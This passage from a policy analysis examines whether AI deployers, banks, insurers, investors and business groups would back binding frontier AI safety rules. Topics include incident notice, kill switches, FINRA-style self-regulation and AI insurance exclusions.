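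John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI companies must report safety incidents to regulators but do not have to tell the businesses that use their models. An airline might therefore keep using a model for scheduling after the developer had reported a serious problem with it to California.

Congress could add a provision to the FRONTIER Act requiring developers to notify business customers. This would probably add little expense, because developers already have to write the report for regulators. Developers could object that telling thousands of customers about a flaw also tells attackers. Software companies often keep a flaw confidential until they have a fix, and Congress could allow a similar delay. According to Mills, the council points out the gap but does not ask for a law to close it.

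The other problem is that shutting down a model abruptly after a safety incident could, as Bailey argued, create new risks at companies that have built it into critical systems. Export controls had already interrupted access to Anthropic's best models in June. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advised companies to plan for such an interruption. By October lawmakers wanted kill switches for AI, but Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when.

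This concern could turn companies that use AI against part of a safety law. Before the government used the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model, a hospital or an airline would want advance notice, time to switch to another model and perhaps an exemption for essential services. Each of these would weaken the power in an emergency. If a model were helping attackers take down power grids, giving its customers a week's notice would let the attackers use it for another week. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring companies that run essential services on AI to keep a working substitute, but that would put a new duty on those companies.

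Axios (2025) reported the launch of an earlier group of this kind, the AI Integrators Council. The eight companies that formed it, including Salesforce, Box and Docusign, build AI into their products or services. The council's director wanted policymakers to take a more nuanced view of the AI industry, so that companies that build on models could help shape the rules.

The US Chamber of Commerce represents a much wider range of AI users. In October 2026, it opposed a package of New York City AI bills in testimony by Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. The Chamber objected to private lawsuits, rewards for whistleblowers and possible criminal penalties, and asked the city to publish clear standards before enforcement. It argued that the bills' broad definitions would cover customer service software and other routine tools that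 do not pose the same risks as frontier systems. It also questioned whether the city needed the bills, since New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act.

Under that argument, the Chamber could accept a narrow frontier law, because a bill that applied only to a handful of developers would avoid the Chamber's main complaint about definitions. But accepting a law because it burdens someone else would not mean the Chamber was willing to lobby for it.

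| Group | Members | What it asks for | Binding duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Nearly fifty large companies, including some that sell AI | Shared defenses, secure use of AI, "sound public policy" | None named |
| America's AI Deployer Council | Seven large companies that use AI | A say in policy, incident information, protection from sudden shutdowns | None requested outright, though notice of incidents could become one |
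| AI Integrators Council | Eight companies that build AI into products or services | Rules that reflect the different roles in the AI industry | None named |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Businesses of all sizes | Narrow rules, clear standards before enforcement, less litigation | None in its New York testimony |

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Banks came closest to a formal role in regulating frontier AI through a proposal modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for US brokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, which usually need the SEC's approval, and it inspects firms and punishes violations. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

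*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how quickly the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI spread. Thomas proposed one in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's used the FINRA structure under the name FARO. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan in July.

An article in Lawfare argues that such a body could solve a collective action problem. A developer that spends two extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. Each might accept the delay if it knew the other had to as well. Insurers were in a similar position over claim formats before HIPAA. A body that every frontier developer must join could impose the delay on all of them, and its technical staff could revise the tests faster than an agency could revise a federal regulation.

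The two main versions differed in who would run the body and what it would do. Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review models. The industry would pay for the staff and computing, and the federal government would oversee the work. Government agencies and national laboratories would help design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Bessent helped develop the Treasury's version, an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that officials had not decided how to fund it, what tests it would require or what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies. Its sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms, which wanted to limit AI's cybersecurity risks, and developers, which were frustrated by the administration's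 inconsistent treatment of their models. Both industries would help set the safety standards.

This is the best evidence that banks wanted something stronger than advice, but it is much weaker than a public request from a bank. It comes from unnamed people describing what officials thought Wall Street wanted.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who often disagree, all praised Hassabis's plan. They had good reason to prefer it to the existing arrangement, because a standing body with published tests would make government interventions more predictable. The government had just forced Anthropic to disable two models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at officials' request before releasing it.

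In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this kind. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the Treasury's plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was reportedly still under consideration on September 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article that cautiously supported it. On September 15, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) described private talks among AI companies about a new safety body.

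At the end of September, Trump and the companies signed a voluntary accord, which he praised as "tremendous self-policing" (Associated Press, *AI companies will 'self-police,' Trump says*, 2026). Like the FINRA proposals, the accord relies on the industry to check itself, but it lacks FINRA's power to punish those who break the rules.

The accord needed no votes in Congress, but a body with the power to fine developers or block their models would almost certainly need a statute, because the SEC's authority covers securities and not the safety of software. The bill would face the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and Congress had not created such a body by December.

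### The objection from financial history

Just before the accord, the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, opposed relying on self-regulation. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, complained that AI companies were raising alarms about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves, and argued for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, wrote that a self-regulatory organization could be one piece of AI regulation but "never the entire thing." Steele worried most that Congress would lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors.

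The history of brokerage regulation gives this view some support. For decades the stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, did much of the regulating themselves. According to a Cato Institute account, experience showed that these bodies were not doing all that regulation required. Congress responded in 1975 by making more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review, and by giving the SEC more power to change the rules. Self-regulation has operated under close government supervision since then, but there have still been failures, and in 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who had kept trading costs artificially high.

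Supporters of a FINRA for AI can answer that they want the supervised version. But supervision depends on the government having staff who can tell when the industry's tests are too weak. By 1975 the SEC had regulated securities for four decades, while the government has no such experience with frontier models. A supervisor that cannot judge the tests would have to trust the developers who designed them. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI would also have a large influence on the rules their future competitors would have to follow, which is the control over entry that Stigler described.

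Some conservatives object for the opposite reason, because they distrust private bodies that use government power. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Courts have not gone that far, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If other courts agree, an AI regulator of this kind could write standards and run tests, but a government agency would have to approve any order to withdraw a model. That would slow the regulator down, and speed is part of the idea's appeal.

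### Insurers

Insurers have a strong interest in knowing how often AI fails, because they pay when it does. So far they have mainly tried to limit what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

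Insurers most fear that one model will fail for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, it will pay between about $80 million and $120 million in almost every year, and it can set its premiums accordingly. But if all 10,000 companies use the same model and the losses come from a flaw in that model, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

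Some insurers cover narrower risks. In 2025 several insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did initially. A company could claim, for example, if its chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent and a customer sued over a wrong answer. To price such a policy, the insurer has to test the tool, so the insurer's customers get an independent check without any law requiring one.

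Insurers would gain from some of the duties in frontier safety bills, especially independent audits and incident reports, which would give them data. But they can protect themselves sooner, and without an act of Congress, by excluding AI losses from their policies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and builders complained that they could not get loans without coverage. In 2002 Congress created a program in which the federal government shares the largest losses. If insurers became alarmed enough about AI to lobby Congress, they might well ask for a similar program instead of safety rules. Unless Congress attached safety duties to it, such a program could make the public pay for AI failures without making developers any safer.

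AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, which owns large insurers, belong to Dimon's alliance and could use it to reach Congress. At least one insurer was less worried than Dimon. Its chief executive argued that the "good guys" had the advantage in cybersecurity, according to a June 2026 headline in Claims Journal.

### Investors and the coming share sales

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and considering going public within a year. Anthropic has since filed for a listing. Public companies must follow rules that protect shareholders, including Sarbanes-Oxley's requirements for executive certifications and internal controls and the SEC's 2023 rule on disclosing cybersecurity risks. Investors will therefore learn more about the risks of any developer that goes public, even if Congress never passes an AI law.

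Some large shareholders already set expectations for how companies handle AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns stakes in thousands of companies, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and companies to manage and explain the risks.

Securities law is a poor substitute for a safety law because it concerns harm to shareholders. Someone who buys $10,000 of a developer's shares can lose at most $10,000, even if one of its models causes $100 billion in damage to other people, so that investor would rationally accept more risk than the public would. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company has more to lose, because damage to banks, airlines and utilities also reduces the value of its other holdings. Such funds asked for stricter accounting rules after Enron, and they have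 the strongest financial reason of any investors to want a frontier safety law.

The funds had already lost a great deal of money in the accounting scandals when they went to Congress, but AI developers have made their early investors richer, at least on paper. Investment banks also earn large fees from share sales, so Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley may hesitate to support rules that would make a developer less valuable just before it goes public. If a major AI failure caused heavy stock market losses, investors' interests could change as quickly as they did in 2002.

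### Why these companies may not press for a safety law

Most large companies now want the models to keep improving. Bank of America says more than 200,000 employees use AI tools, and JPMorgan has nearly 1,000 AI applications in use, from fraud detection to document review. Some of this use is still light, with Bank of America's employees entering about 400,000 prompts a day, or roughly two each. In a survey that Almazora cites, banks with more than $50 billion in assets expected AI to cut their expenses by 5.6 percent over the next two to three years, but only 11 percent of all the banks surveyed could measure any savings yet. The expected gains are probably enough to make a bank wary of a rule that could delay the next model.

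Banks also have reason to fear that any debate about AI and finance will end in more rules for them. They have sometimes complained about having to hold capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks, which are hard to measure. In 2026 the federal banking agencies left AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, outside their guidance. In September, state attorneys general asked Congress to do the opposite, warning that AI threatened the financial system (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). If a bank joined their campaign, Congress might impose strict duties on Anthropic and OpenAI, but also new ones on the bank.

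Contracts can meet some of the same needs as a law. A large company can require its AI supplier to report incidents within a day, give 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model, or pay for an outage. JPMorgan had a further advantage through Project Glasswing, which let it look for flaws in its own systems before criminals had a model as capable. A community bank cannot negotiate terms like these and usually relies on software that someone else maintains. The companies with the most influence in Washington therefore need a law least, much as large companies could manage fifty state data breach laws without a federal one.

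But when a criminal uses a model against a bank that has no contract with its developer, the bank cannot make the developer test the model, watch for misuse or keep it off the market. The same is true of a water utility or a hospital. The risk of such misuse gives companies outside the AI industry their strongest case for binding rules on developers, and it is where a bank's interest in safety is closest to the public's.

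Advocacy groups have made that case more directly than banks have. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for mandatory government safety standards, independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that the companies' voluntary commitments would fall short without binding federal standards. In Yandle's terms, these groups are the Baptists, and support from more bootleggers, the businesses that stand to gain from regulation, would help them.

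At least one member of Dimon's alliance has gone nearly as far on testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for a law requiring the government to test the most advanced models before release. It also proposed a serious debate about whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft's lobbyists were urging the Senate to keep a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

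Microsoft sells AI and also depends on models that other companies build, so it does not represent ordinary users of the technology. It may also expect the testing requirement to burden OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than itself, if their models are usually the most advanced. That would fit Kennard's account of why some utilities supported climate rules. Still, Microsoft has specifically asked for a binding duty on frontier developers, which neither Dimon's alliance nor the Deployer Council has done.
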